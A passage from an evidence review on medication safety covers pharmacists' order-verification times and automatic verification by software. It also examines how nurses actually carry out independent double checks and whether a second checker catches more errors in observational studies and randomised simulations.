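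A simpler explanation is that busy half hours bring both more phone calls and more prescriptions, so the calls themselves might do no harm. Flynn and colleagues observed the pharmacy without changing anything, so their data cannot show which explanation is right. But if interruptions do harm mainly by taking time, it makes sense that Family found no significant effect after giving the time back. Family also expected a large effect, partly because of reading the 1999 study as showing that interruptions and distractions doubled errors, but the rates for individual sets differ by only about a sixth.

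### How long pharmacists spend on an order

Hospital pharmacists often verify an order in a few seconds. In a study discussed in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, by Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, Dakwa and colleagues recorded pharmacists' screens at an academic hospital to see whether complex orders took longer to verify. Pharmacists spent an average of 8.0 seconds on low-complexity orders, 23.7 on moderate ones and 18.6 on high ones, with 30 orders in each group. The main analysis found no significant differences, but a secondary one found that high-complexity orders took longer than low-complexity ones.

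Pharmacists still spent longer on some orders than on others. Moderately complex orders took almost three times as long as simple ones on average, but times within each group varied so widely that 30 orders were too few to measure the difference well. More surprisingly, the most complex orders took no longer than the moderate ones. The researchers' measure of complexity, based partly on whether a drug was high-alert and on pharmacists' survey answers, may not match what slows pharmacists down in practice.

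Ojha and colleagues estimated how long pharmacists took to check a much larger set of orders at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals, all for ten common medicines. The median was 10 seconds. A quarter of the orders took 4 seconds or less, and another quarter took 34 seconds or more. These times surprised the researchers, who had listed what a full review should cover: the form of the medicine, route, dose, frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicates, interactions and other reasons not to give it. A pharmacist who spends 4 seconds on an order has less than half a second for each item.

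In so short a time, the pharmacist could not have opened the chart, looked up kidney function and recalculated the dose, but may have done so just before. Ojha and colleagues started the clock when the pharmacist verified the previous order or opened the queue, whichever came later. If a newly admitted patient has eight orders, a pharmacist might spend a minute reading the chart for the first and then approve the other seven in a few seconds each. The reading would be included only in the first order's time.

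Software may also have screened the order for interactions already, and some orders need little thought. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, had the shortest median time, at 5 seconds. Long times are also ambiguous, because a pharmacist who takes a phone call with an order open appears to be reviewing it thoroughly. To learn how speed relates to thoroughness, researchers would have to plant errors in realistic orders and compare how long pharmacists spent on the orders whose errors they caught and those whose errors they missed.

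### Letting software approve routine orders

If many orders get only a few seconds of attention, a hospital could let software approve the simplest ones, using rules that staff write in advance, so that pharmacists have more time for the rest. This is called automatic verification. In *Analysis of Auto-Verified Medication Orders*, Babcock and Nelson describe the rules at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The software always approved contrast dyes for scans, infant formula and stock medicines in certain areas such as the emergency department. In the adult and psychiatric hospitals, it left an order for a pharmacist if the order set off a serious warning or if the drug was on an excluded list, which included antibiotics that act throughout the body. In September 2021, alerts stopped automatic verification 401 times, and nearly half of those alerts concerned allergies.

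According to *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification* in Becker's Hospital Review, the share of US hospitals that use autoverification rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023. These figures include hospitals that autoverify any orders at all, so they don't measure the share of orders that are autoverified. *Medication Dispensing*, guidance from the US hospital accreditor Joint Commission, does not allow hospitals to exempt a list of medicines from a pharmacist's review. It makes exceptions when waiting could harm the patient, or when a practitioner such as an emergency doctor controls the ordering, preparation and administration of the medicine.

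Becker's Hospital Review reports that a working group of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists called this a "catch-22". Regulators want evidence before they accept wider use, but hospitals cannot collect that evidence without using the software. Ojha and colleagues partly avoided this problem by running their rules in the background while pharmacists reviewed 13,404 orders as usual, without seeing the software's results.

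Pharmacists approved 13,133 of the orders, and 7,388 of those also met the rules. Pharmacists changed or rejected some of the other 271, and the rest were cancelled before verification. Of these 271, 105 met the rules, so the software would have let them through. Most of the differences were minor. Fifty-one were schedule changes, such as giving a stomach medicine before meals, and in 19 the software and the pharmacist kept different copies of a duplicate order. The researchers found no significant safety concerns.

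In the study, pharmacists approved 98.6% of the orders that met the rules, only slightly more than the 98.0% they approved overall. Of the orders that met the rules, 1.4% were changed or cancelled, compared with 2.8% of those that did not, so the rules only weakly separated safer orders from riskier ones.

The comparison is also circular because it treats the pharmacist's decision as correct. If a pharmacist approved a bad order in 4 seconds and the software would have approved it too, the study counted it as a success. Agreement between the two shows that the software would have changed few decisions, but not that the decisions were right.

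Ellison, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-verification Resulting in Medication Errors in the Emergency Department*, looked directly for errors by reviewing 1,003 past emergency orders. Among adults' orders for antibiotics and drugs that prevent blood clots, they found errors in 32 of 251 that software had approved and 10 of 251 that pharmacists had approved. For children, the numbers were 14 of 251 and 4 of 250. In both age groups, the error rate was more than three times as high in orders approved by software, and wrong doses were the most common problem. However, the software and the pharmacists approved orders for different drugs, which may explain some of the difference.

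*Retrospective Review for Medication Dose Errors in Pediatric Emergency Department Medication Orders* (2021) reports much more reassuring results from a year of records at a children's emergency department. Of 32,928 orders that bypassed a pharmacist, 107 (0.3%) were potentially erroneous, and none caused identifiable harm. But the researchers looked only at doses more than 20% outside the standard range, whereas Ellison and colleagues also checked the frequency, the reason for the medicine and whether it was a duplicate. The 2021 study also had no comparison with orders that pharmacists had reviewed, so it cannot show how many of the 107 potential errors pharmacists would have caught.

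The time savings so far are modest. Ojha and colleagues estimate that their rules could free 28.7 hours of pharmacists' time a week across all the Mayo hospitals, less than one full-time job. This may be too low, because they multiplied the number of orders by the median time of 10 seconds, and the slowest quarter of orders took far longer. But the estimate also leaves out the work of keeping the rules up to date, which would reduce the savings. Babcock and Nelson's estimate of 31 to 37 minutes saved is the total time 16 doses would otherwise have waited for verification, not pharmacists' working time.

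A pharmacist's review need not delay emergency treatment. *Pharmacy Optimization of Antibiotic Verification and Preparation for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* describes a Pittsburgh children's hospital that reorganised its pharmacists' queue so that they saw urgent antibiotic orders first. The share of antibiotic orders that pharmacists verified before the dose was given rose from 63% to 93%, while the median time to a child's first intravenous antibiotic went from 50 minutes to 51. The hospital did not record errors, so it could not tell whether the extra reviews made treatment safer.

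With automatic verification, no pharmacist has the chance to notice a problem the rules don't cover, such as a medicine that makes no sense for the patient's illness. A gap in the rules also lets the same kind of error through every time, whereas one pharmacist may catch what another misses. In return, pharmacists have fewer routine orders to check and more time for difficult ones. None of these studies measured whether pharmacists catch more errors in the orders that remain.

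## How do nurses carry out double checks that are meant to be independent?

Nurses mostly carry out these checks together. When a hospital requires an independent double check, a second nurse usually takes part, but the first nurse tells the second what to expect, or the two talk through the steps side by side. At the children's hospital with the most detailed observations, nurses double-checked more than 90% of the doses that required it, but only about 1% independently.

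### What observers saw in Sydney

Westbrook's team collected these figures at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney between April and September 2016. On nine medical and surgical wards, 298 nurses agreed to take part, more than 95% of the nursing staff. Observers watched them give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, on weekdays and weekends between 7 am and 10 pm.

Under the hospital's policy for independent checks, the second nurse had to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the medicine and any liquid used to dilute it, the calculation, the preparation and the patient's identity. The policy ruled out hints, and a flow chart set out each nurse's role. But the policy also required the second nurse to do all this in the first nurse's presence, which makes hints hard to avoid, because a second nurse who can see the filled syringe already knows the amount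 the first nurse arrived at.

Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications trained for eight weeks. Each observer picked a participating nurse at random, followed them and recorded every dose on a handheld device. The observers counted a double check as independent only if the nurses separately did every step the observer could see (comparing the medicine with the chart, checking the amount in the syringe and checking the final preparation). They classed a check as primed if one nurse gave the other information at any step, and as incomplete if the nurses left out a step. The observers agreed well with the lead observer on these categories, with a kappa above 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

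Of the 3,563 doses that required an independent double check, 36 (1.0%) got one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, and 231 (6.5%) got an incomplete check or none.

The "primed" category included both nurses who said only the drug's name and nurses who read out the drug, dose and volume. The researchers could not tell whether heavier priming did more harm. The "independent" category could also include checks that were not independent, because an observer cannot see whether the second nurse is working out the dose or just looking at the chart.

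The nurses knew that someone was watching them, which probably made them follow the policy more closely than usual. Independent checks may therefore have been even rarer on ordinary days. The nurses also made no effort to hide that they were checking together, which suggests they regarded this as the normal way to do a double check.

### Errors in the doses that nurses double-checked

The observers recorded what each nurse gave but did not look at the child's medication chart. A reviewer later compared the record with the chart without knowing whether anyone had double-checked the dose. This matters because someone who had just watched two nurses check a syringe carefully might be more likely to assume that it was right.

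The reviewer counted all medication administration errors except doses given at the wrong time. One dose could contain several errors, so 72 errors per 100 doses does not mean that 72% of doses contained an error. The reviewer also rated how much harm each error could have caused.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses double-checked | 3,332 | 416 |
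| Independent double checks | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 double-checked doses | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 other doses | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
| Odds ratio for greater potential severity (95% confidence interval) | 0.86 (0.65–1.15) | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) |

Where the policy required a double check, the researchers found no significant association between double-checking and errors. But the result is imprecise because nurses followed the policy so often that there were only 231 doses to compare with, and some of those had received part of a double check. If half of the doses without a full double check contained an error, an odds ratio of 0.65 would mean that 39% of double-checked doses did, while an odds ratio of 1.21 would mean 55%. The study is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

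The 231 doses may also have been safer to begin with, if nurses skipped the check mainly when they felt sure of the dose. That would hide a benefit of double-checking. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but they had no measure of the nurse's confidence.

Double checks were optional for medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses double-checked about a quarter of these doses anyway, and those doses had fewer errors. Most of the difference was in dose errors, with 17 per 100 double-checked doses and 29 per 100 others.

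This might be because the checks worked, or because of who asked for them and when. Nurses were more likely to choose a double check if they had less than two years' experience, were not doing something else at the same time, were working after 6 pm or were giving a medicine other than by mouth. Even after adjustment for such differences, nurses who ask for a check may be more careful in other ways. But nurses may also ask for help with the hardest doses, in which case the odds ratio understates how useful the checks were.

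Nurses also primed 409 of the 416 optional checks, so priming cannot explain why those checks looked better. A colleague may pay more attention when a nurse has a real doubt than when the nurse only needs a signature. The difference could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for the two odds ratios overlap widely.

In the 2026 article, Westbrook writes that the study found no association between double-checking and errors. This is true of the required checks but leaves out the optional ones. The result for optional checks would support the article's argument that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one.

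The study cannot show whether independent double checks work, because there were too few to analyse on their own and the researchers had to combine them with the primed checks. To test this, researchers have had to run simulations in which they can make nurses check separately.

Even primed checks took a lot of time. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each one, or 7.9 minutes for intravenous medicines. With about 1,800 doses a day, 69% of which required a double check, this came to roughly 133 hours of nursing time a day and A$2.7 million a year. These figures exclude the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. The estimates in Westbrook's 2026 article are higher, at about 300 hours a day and $4.5 million a year, for a children's hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses a day.

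### Separate dose calculations in Derby

Alsulami's doctoral thesis, *Medication errors in children* (2013), seems to show far more independent checking, but its figure of 30% covers only one step, the dose calculation. The thesis reports observations of 2,000 doses given to 876 patients at the Derbyshire Children's Hospital in Britain between April and July 2012. The hospital required two nurses to check every medicine.

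Alsulami tracked 11 steps for every dose and four more for intravenous medicines. One step required the two nurses to calculate the dose separately and then compare answers, which they did for 591 of the 2,000 doses. For the other steps, Alsulami recorded whether both nurses had taken part, not whether they had worked separately. Both nurses checked the drug for 98% of doses, the measured amount for 99% and the patient's identity for 96%. These rates could have been just as high even if one nurse had primed the other every time.

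The 30% in Derby and the 1% in Sydney are compatible because a check in Sydney counted as independent only if the nurses did all three visible steps separately. If they did each step separately 30% of the time, and doing one step separately did not change the chance of doing the others separately, they would do all three separately in 2.7% of checks (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

The 30% may be somewhat low, because an experienced nurse could work out a familiar dose mentally without the observer noticing. Painkillers such as paracetamol and ibuprofen made up 62% of the doses. Alsulami writes only that separate calculation was often "not obviously performed".

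Nurses did their calculations separately for 48% of doses at weekends and 25% on weekdays. Alsulami suggests they faced fewer interruptions at weekends. But intravenous medicines made up 32% of weekend doses and only 11% of weekday doses, and nurses may take more care over calculations for these. At weekends, both nurses were also less likely to be at the bedside when the child got the medicine (68%, compared with 87% on weekdays), which fewer interruptions would not explain.

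Alsulami found 191 medication administration errors, or 9.6 per 100 doses. In 64 of them, nurses left the medicine for a parent to give and did not watch. None of the 191 errors was a wrong dose, even though nurses did not visibly do a separate calculation for 70% of doses. The separate calculations may have been unnecessary, but a single observer following up to 15 steps as they happened could also easily have missed a wrong dose. In Sydney, where a reviewer compared records afterwards, dose errors were the most common errors among medicines with optional checks.

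Alsulami then surveyed nurses at the same hospital. Of the 119 eligible nurses, 48 replied. Forty said they knew exactly what the double check should involve, and 35 of them wrote a description. Only one of the 35 descriptions matched the policy, which included having the two nurses check the dose separately. Others wrote answers such as "double check all children's medications". More than half of the 48 said the hospital had never trained them specifically in double-checking.

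A nurse who gives a short answer on a form may still know the policy. But other answers suggest that nurses do not reliably report how they check. When Alsulami asked which parts of the check got the least attention, nobody who answered named any, although Alsulami had just seen nurses omit the separate calculation for most doses. Similarly, 45 of the 48 said the procedure was no easier to follow at weekends than on weekdays.

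The nurses neglected the procedure even though all 48 considered double checks effective or very effective at detecting errors. Half said that a nurse working alone should not give any medicine. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey of cancer nurses, found similarly strong support. Only 7% of them thought they made too many checks, but 28% agreed that double checks were often a superficial routine.

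### Why nurses check together

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes how nurses double-check medicines on three busy children's wards in England. A researcher who was also an experienced children's pharmacist spent 230 hours on the wards and interviewed 19 people, including staff and parents. All three wards required independent double checks for most medicines, but nurses completed very few. One nurse described how a colleague would hold up a bottle and say, "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml", and the second nurse would just answer yes or no.

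Nurses told the researcher that they lacked the people and time to do more. Finding a colleague can take longer than the check itself. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland report in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) that nurses in the intensive care unit of a Michigan children's hospital took between 2 and 32 minutes to find a second nurse, and 7.5 minutes on average. By then the first nurse is behind schedule and the second has left other work unfinished, and the quickest way for them to finish is to tell the second nurse the first nurse's result.

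The layout of a ward can have the same effect. On one of the English wards, a computer on a large trolley took up one person's space in the medicines room, so two nurses barely had room to work together, let alone separately. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, the 2026 systematic review, describes a study of newly qualified nurses in Australia who got a second check in 97% of cases when preparing a medicine but only 80% at the bedside. Colleagues were already in the medicines room but had to make an extra trip to the bedside.

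Lack of staff is probably not the whole explanation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. The item they completed most often was checking the dose, which fewer than half did. They were not on a working ward, so they cannot have skipped items because their own patients were waiting.

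Familiar medicines also make the check seem pointless. A nurse on one of the English wards who had given the same dose on three shifts said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The order would still be right if it was correct on Wednesday and the child's condition had not changed. But each dose is prepared separately, and a nurse can pick up the wrong bottle or draw up the wrong amount each time.

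Nurses in the Netherlands made similar judgements. Van Stralen, van Eikenhorst and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating deviations and considerations in daily practice when double-checking high-risk medication administration* that nurses often departed from their hospitals' rules. According to the 2026 review, the 77 nurses in the study were more likely to ask for a double check if the medicine seemed dangerous, the calculation was hard or they lacked experience, and less likely if they knew the medicine well.

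In effect, these nurses were using their own version of a rule that reserves double checks for risky doses. This saves time, but it works only if nurses can tell when they might be making a mistake. A nurse who has mistaken 20 pounds for 20 kilograms does not doubt the dose and has no reason to ask for help.

Trust in a colleague can make a check less thorough too. In an Australian study in the review, nurses were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the others involved. Junior nurses in New Zealand were reluctant to ask senior colleagues for a check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. The same deference can make it hard for a junior nurse acting as second checker to tell a senior nurse that their syringe is wrong.

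An emergency department in Hong Kong appointed senior nurses as designated checkers for high-alert medicines. The role required special training and at least five years in emergency care. In *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 of these checkers, three of whom had less than five years in the department, and 11 of the nurses whose work they checked. Nurses valued the checkers' experience, but they had trouble finding one at night, and some junior nurses relied on the checker too much.

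The Hong Kong interviews also show why a second nurse may have nothing independent to check against. In emergencies, doctors often gave orders quickly and aloud, and one nurse was not always sure of having remembered the dose correctly. If the second nurse did not hear the order, the first nurse's memory may be the only source, so both nurses could calculate correctly and still give the wrong dose.

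Lau and colleagues say that their separate study of emergency departments at five hospitals found that nurses were more likely to follow the whole procedure with a designated checker than with whichever colleague was free. This is encouraging, but hospitals that appoint designated checkers may also train their staff better or pay more attention to medication safety, which could explain the difference.

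### Two signatures on the record

Hospitals usually require both nurses to sign for a dose, but the second nurse's signature looks the same whether that nurse recalculated the dose or just agreed with the first. Sutherland and colleagues conclude that primed checking developed on the English wards as a way to meet the two-signature rule.

Software can enforce the signature more strictly without improving the check. At the Michigan hospital, when a nurse scanned a medicine that needed a double check, the computer locked on that screen until a second nurse signed. Once the second nurse arrived, the two needed 5.25 to 8.5 minutes to complete the record. Konwinski and colleagues argue that this added to the time pressure and made nurses less likely to be thorough.

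The evidence on technology is mixed, but it seems to help when it does part of the checking and to hinder when it only adds a login. In Sydney, the odds that nurses did a required double check were 28% lower with the electronic medication system than with paper charts. The researchers suggest this was because two nurses had to log in, which took longer than signing on paper. Nurses in two Dutch hospitals, however, told researchers that barcode systems made double-checking easier. According to the 2026 review, the software there did five of the seven comparisons automatically.

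On one of the English wards, nurses often overrode the barcode system and signed by hand because laptops were in use elsewhere, wristband printers failed, and spilled liquid medicine had made some barcodes unreadable.

Sutherland and colleagues suggest that independent double checks serve the organisation's wish for control more than any concern of the nurses. But in their interviews, a nurse in charge of medication safety said that no law required two nurses to check medicines given by mouth. Managers had asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the rule, and it refused. As in the Derby survey, people who rarely followed the procedure as written could still want to keep it.

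### Attempts to get nurses to follow the procedure

Only four of the 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* tested ways to get nurses to follow double-checking rules more often. The table below gives the review's account of these four.

| Setting | What staff tried | What researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two US rehabilitation units, 2006 | Training, posters and stickers for the second nurse to sign | Insulin doses with a recorded double check | 35% | 72% |
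| Malaysian newborn intensive care unit, 2005–2006 | Feedback, lectures, posters and a written procedure | Doses for which observers saw a second check of the calculation | 79% | 5% |
| Imaging service at a US children's hospital, 2014–2015 | Meetings, reminders, frequent feedback and a check built into the pause before a procedure | Infusion pump settings that two people verified | 0% | 90% |
| Large Chinese hospital, from 2013 | A rule requiring independent double checks of high-alert medicines, with barcode tracking and audits | Compliance found in inspections and nursing records | Not given | 100% |

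All four measured whether staff completed or recorded a check. As the review describes them, none separately counted how many checks were independent. The Chinese hospital required independent checks, but its 100% came from inspections and nursing records, and a record cannot show whether one nurse told the other the answer. A similar audit in Sydney could have found that nurses followed the rule for more than 90% of doses.

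The insulin stickers had a similar weakness. They made it easy for the second nurse to sign, so the rise from 35% to 72% could reflect more checks, better records of the same checks, or both.

The Malaysian study is the only one of the four in which observers watched nurses covertly, and the only one in which checking got worse. Its researchers attributed this mainly to a lack of free colleagues and to nurses' reluctance to interrupt those who were busy. The fall from 79% to 5% is so steep that observers may also have counted checks differently in the second year. The lectures and posters did not make a second nurse available, but nurses did improve on several other steps that they could do alone.

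The imaging service had the most convincing success. Staff tried 24 rounds of small changes and built the check into a pause that the team already took before each procedure, so nobody had to look for a colleague. They caught and corrected four pump errors before these reached a patient, with little delay. Nobody knows how many errors they missed, but catching four is better evidence of a benefit than an increase in signatures.

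At the Michigan hospital, at least four projects in five years tried to get nurses to follow the double-checking procedure, but medication error rates hardly changed. The intensive care unit then tried single checks, with exceptions including chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. Nurses could still ask a colleague when they had a question. In the following year, the error rate for medicines that had needed a double check fell from 1.21% to 0.78%, and time spent looking for a second nurse fell by 95%.

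That is not strong evidence that single checks are safer, because the unit had no comparison group and staff had just attended sessions about medication safety, which could have made them more careful. Konwinski and colleagues do not explain how the hospital counted errors, but it probably relied on reports, since the rates were so low. A later evaluation of the change covered 4,417 children over 40 months and, according to Westbrook, found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths. If nurses in Michigan checked much as those in Sydney did, the unit gave up mostly primed checks, so we can't tell much from the results about what it would lose by giving up independent ones.

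To make independence easier to record, the 2026 review suggests that each nurse enter a dose calculation into the computer separately and that the software flag any difference. A nurse could still ask a colleague for the answer and type it in, but the hospital would have two calculations to compare rather than just the names of two nurses. None of the four improvement studies tried this.

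## Does a second checker catch more errors than one?

A second checker probably catches some errors that one person would miss, but far fewer than hospitals have been led to expect. In a randomised simulation published in March 2026, pairs of nurses who checked separately caught 78% of planted errors, compared with 66% for nurses who checked alone. Only the experienced nurses did better in pairs. Nobody has shown that catching these extra errors reduces harm to patients.

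### Two readings of the same studies

For most of the time that hospitals have required double checks, they had little evidence that the checks worked. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) is a systematic review of research up to October 2018. It covers 13 studies, three of which the reviewers rated as good quality. Six of the 13, including Alsulami's good-quality study in Derby, measured whether nurses did their double checks but not whether the checks reduced errors. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm.

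ISMP replied seven weeks later in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It accepted that most of the research is weak, but argued that all seven studies that compared error rates favour double checks, and that hospitals should keep using them for a few of the most dangerous medicines. The table below gives the seven results as Koyama and colleagues report them.

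| Study | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Australian rehabilitation wards, 1992 | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks, 2.98 with single checks | Errors came from charts and incident reports |
| Australian hospital, 2002 | 4 errors in seven months with double checks, 5 with single checks | Errors came from incident reports only |
| Finnish hospital, 2015 | Odds ratio for an error with double checks 0.44 (0.27–0.72) | Nobody assigned doses to single or double checks |
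| US insulin trial, 2016 | Odds ratio 0.85 (0.59–1.21) | Nurses reported their own errors in one group, but researchers reviewed charts in the other |
| Twelve rural US hospitals, 2016 | 9 of 10 errors reached patients despite double checks, 16 of 23 despite single checks | Very few errors |
| Imaging service at a US children's hospital, 2016 | Intercepted errors fell from 4 a month to 1 after double checks began | Staff reported their own errors |
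| US simulation, 2018 | Double checks caught more of both planted errors | The two groups gave different drugs |

The 1992 trial is the largest, with 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. Its researchers randomised the order in which wards used single and double checks. Double checks cut recorded errors by 29%, preventing about one for every 1,160 doses. But errors fell on every ward as the study went on, perhaps because staff knew about it. The records also probably missed most errors, since the recorded error rate was about 0.3% of doses, whereas Koyama and colleagues give 20% to 25% as the usual range. The trial covered only medicines that patients swallowed, inhaled or had applied to the skin, and most of these are not among the medicines ISMP wants nurses to double-check.

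The Finnish study has better data on errors, because observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses and compared what they saw with the patients' records. Nurses had double-checked 81% of the doses. If a quarter of single-checked doses contained an error, an odds ratio of 0.44 would mean about 13% of double-checked doses did. That is a large benefit, much larger than the later study in Sydney found for required checks. As in Sydney, though, nurses who skipped the second check may have been busier or less careful in other ways.

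ISMP's claim about all seven studies is too generous. In the rural hospitals, 90% of errors got past double checks and 70% got past single checks, which if anything favours single checks. ISMP may have compared the 9 errors with the 16, but those counts mean little unless we know how many doses were checked each way. In the 2002 study, the difference was only one error. Staff at the imaging service intercepted fewer errors, which could mean that they made fewer or that they caught a smaller share.

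Koyama and colleagues overstate their case too. They describe the evidence as insufficient in the abstract but conclude that there is "generally an absence of effectiveness" in reducing errors and harm. ISMP is right to object to this, because no study in the review measured harm, so the review could not show that double checks fail to reduce it.

They also disagree about how much a benefit would matter. Koyama and colleagues point out that only about 1% to 4% of administration errors harm the patient, so even a check that prevents many errors may prevent little harm. ISMP replies that this average doesn't apply to drugs such as intravenous heparin, where a mistake is much more likely to be serious. This is a good reason to choose carefully which drugs to double-check, but it doesn't show that double-checking works for high-risk drugs. By ISMP's count, only two of the studies tested double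 checks reserved for them.

### Earlier simulations

The sharpest disagreement is over a 2018 simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), which randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses caring for a simulated adult patient. Some pairs had to give insulin, which hospital policy required them to double-check, and the others had to give midazolam, a sedative that needed only a single check. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug.

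| Planted error | Caught with single check | Caught with double check | Odds ratio for detection (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong dose for weight | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90–27.74) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0–408.5) |

Koyama and colleagues classify this study as finding no significant association, while ISMP describes the double check as significantly better at catching the wrong vial. Both can be right, probably because of the number of pairs behind each percentage. For the dose error, the odds ratio and its interval match 7 catches among 21 double-checking pairs and 2 among 22 single-checking pairs. For the wrong vial, they match 11 out of 11 and 7 out of 13, which would mean that only 24 of the 43 pairs counted towards that result.

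With those numbers, the lower end of the interval for the wrong vial is 0.97 before rounding, so the interval just includes 1, the value for no difference. But Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to a sample as small as two dozen pairs of nurses, gives a p-value of about 0.02, which most researchers would call significant. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which calculation one prefers.

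The choice of drugs is a bigger problem than the statistics. Nurses know that insulin is dangerous and may check an insulin vial more carefully than a midazolam vial whatever the policy requires, so the study cannot separate the effect of the second nurse from the effect of the drug.

Two-thirds of the nurse pairs missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, the second nurse made things worse. According to ISMP, a more experienced nurse talked a less experienced colleague out of acting on a suspected error, when the colleague might have acted on it if working alone.

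Alsulami ran a smaller simulation with 21 nurses at a British children's hospital. Each nurse prepared and gave medicines to dummy patients, once alone and once with a colleague. The planted problems included prescribing errors and drugs the patient should not have had. Nurses caught 49 of 76 problems (64%) alone and 37 of 42 (88%) in pairs. They also made four mistakes of their own alone and one in pairs. The two conditions used different patient scenarios, so some of the gap may be because the paired scenarios had easier problems.

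Both simulations suggest that a second nurse helps catch substantially more errors. Neither was large enough to estimate the benefit precisely, and neither compared single checks with double checks that the researchers had ensured were independent.

### The 2026 randomised trial

Westbrook's team designed their trial to compare single checks with independent double checks. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who worked in pairs in 41 two-hour sessions. The nurses gave sets of medicines that contained planted errors, using each method for some of the sets. The researchers randomised the order of the methods and the sets of medicines. Because the same nurses used both methods, any difference between the methods cannot be due to one group having better nurses.

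The nurses gave 1,160 doses, with 640 chances to detect an error, and caught 72.2% of the errors overall.

| Nurses | Caught with single checks | Caught with independent double checks | Adjusted rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01–1.21) |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86–1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

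Single checks caught 66.3% of errors, and independent double checks caught 11.4 percentage points more, a relative increase of 17%. Adjusting for other differences between the checks reduced the relative increase to 11% (adjusted ratio 1.11). That would raise the detection rate to about 74%, a gain of 7 points. The confidence interval for the ratio starts at 1.01, so the true gain could be close to zero.

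Checking in pairs helped experienced nurses a great deal but had no measurable benefit for newer nurses. A rough calculation that treats the groups as separate suggests that, if experience made no difference, a gap this large between the two ratios would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But this was a secondary analysis, and the newer nurses seem to have accounted for only about three in ten of the chances to catch an error. The interval for newer nurses runs from a 14% loss to an 11% gain, so a second check might still help them a little.

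Part of the explanation is that the experienced nurses caught fewer errors than the newer nurses when checking alone, so they had more room to improve. The trial does not show why they caught fewer. Years of giving familiar medicines without incident may make nurses check less closely, or newer nurses may follow the steps they learned in training more strictly.

The other part is social loafing, which the researchers defined as reduced individual performance when working in pairs. To measure it, they compared how many errors a nurse caught when checking alone with how many the same nurse caught as the first checker in a pair. The job is the same in both cases, and the only intended difference is that in a pair, someone else will check afterwards.

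Newer nurses performed 26% better alone than as first checkers. If they caught 73% of errors alone, they would have caught only about 58% as first checkers. The second nurse then brought the pair up to 67%, recovering about 9 of the 15 points lost on the first check.

This comparison measures performance, and effort is only one possible explanation for it. A first checker might also rush because a colleague is waiting, or lose concentration when handing over. The cause doesn't change the detection rate, but it does affect which remedy would work. A hospital could solve the problem of waiting by having the second nurse come later, but that wouldn't help a first nurse who relies on the second check.

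Pairs of nurses caught more planted errors than single nurses, but Westbrook's 2026 article gives a misleading account of this result. It reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect these errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. The 10% must describe how one nurse performed as first checker, before the second nurse's catches were counted.

The trial supports a strong case against requiring independent double checks for every dose, but it does not support the article's broader argument that hospitals should stop requiring them. Independent double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines (interval 2.1 to 7.8 minutes) and made no measurable difference for newer nurses. For an experienced nurse preparing chemotherapy, however, catching 82% of errors instead of 63% would halve the number missed, which could easily justify the extra five minutes.

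Both methods would probably catch a smaller share of errors on a real ward than in the simulation. The simulation had 55 chances to catch an error for every 100 doses, so, as in Family's experiments, participants had more reason to expect errors than they would at work. The gap between the methods could shrink if second checkers become as complacent as first checkers, or grow if nurses checking alone become careless faster than pairs do.

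Nurses in the simulation also had to check independently. They overwhelmingly told the researchers that they could not do this on a busy ward, and the observations in Sydney support this. The trial therefore measured what nurses can achieve with a procedure they almost never follow, and did not include the primed checks they usually do.

### Rechecked prescriptions and the 95% figure

Older evidence for double checks in pharmacy comes from rechecking finished work. *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take*, published in Pharmacy Times in 2003, describes a study in which community pharmacists rechecked 5,700 randomly chosen prescriptions that were awaiting collection and found errors in 4.2%. In another study, pharmacists compared 15,600 completed prescription forms with their computer labels and found discrepancies in 2.6%. About half the errors in each study seem to have been potentially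 significant for the patient.

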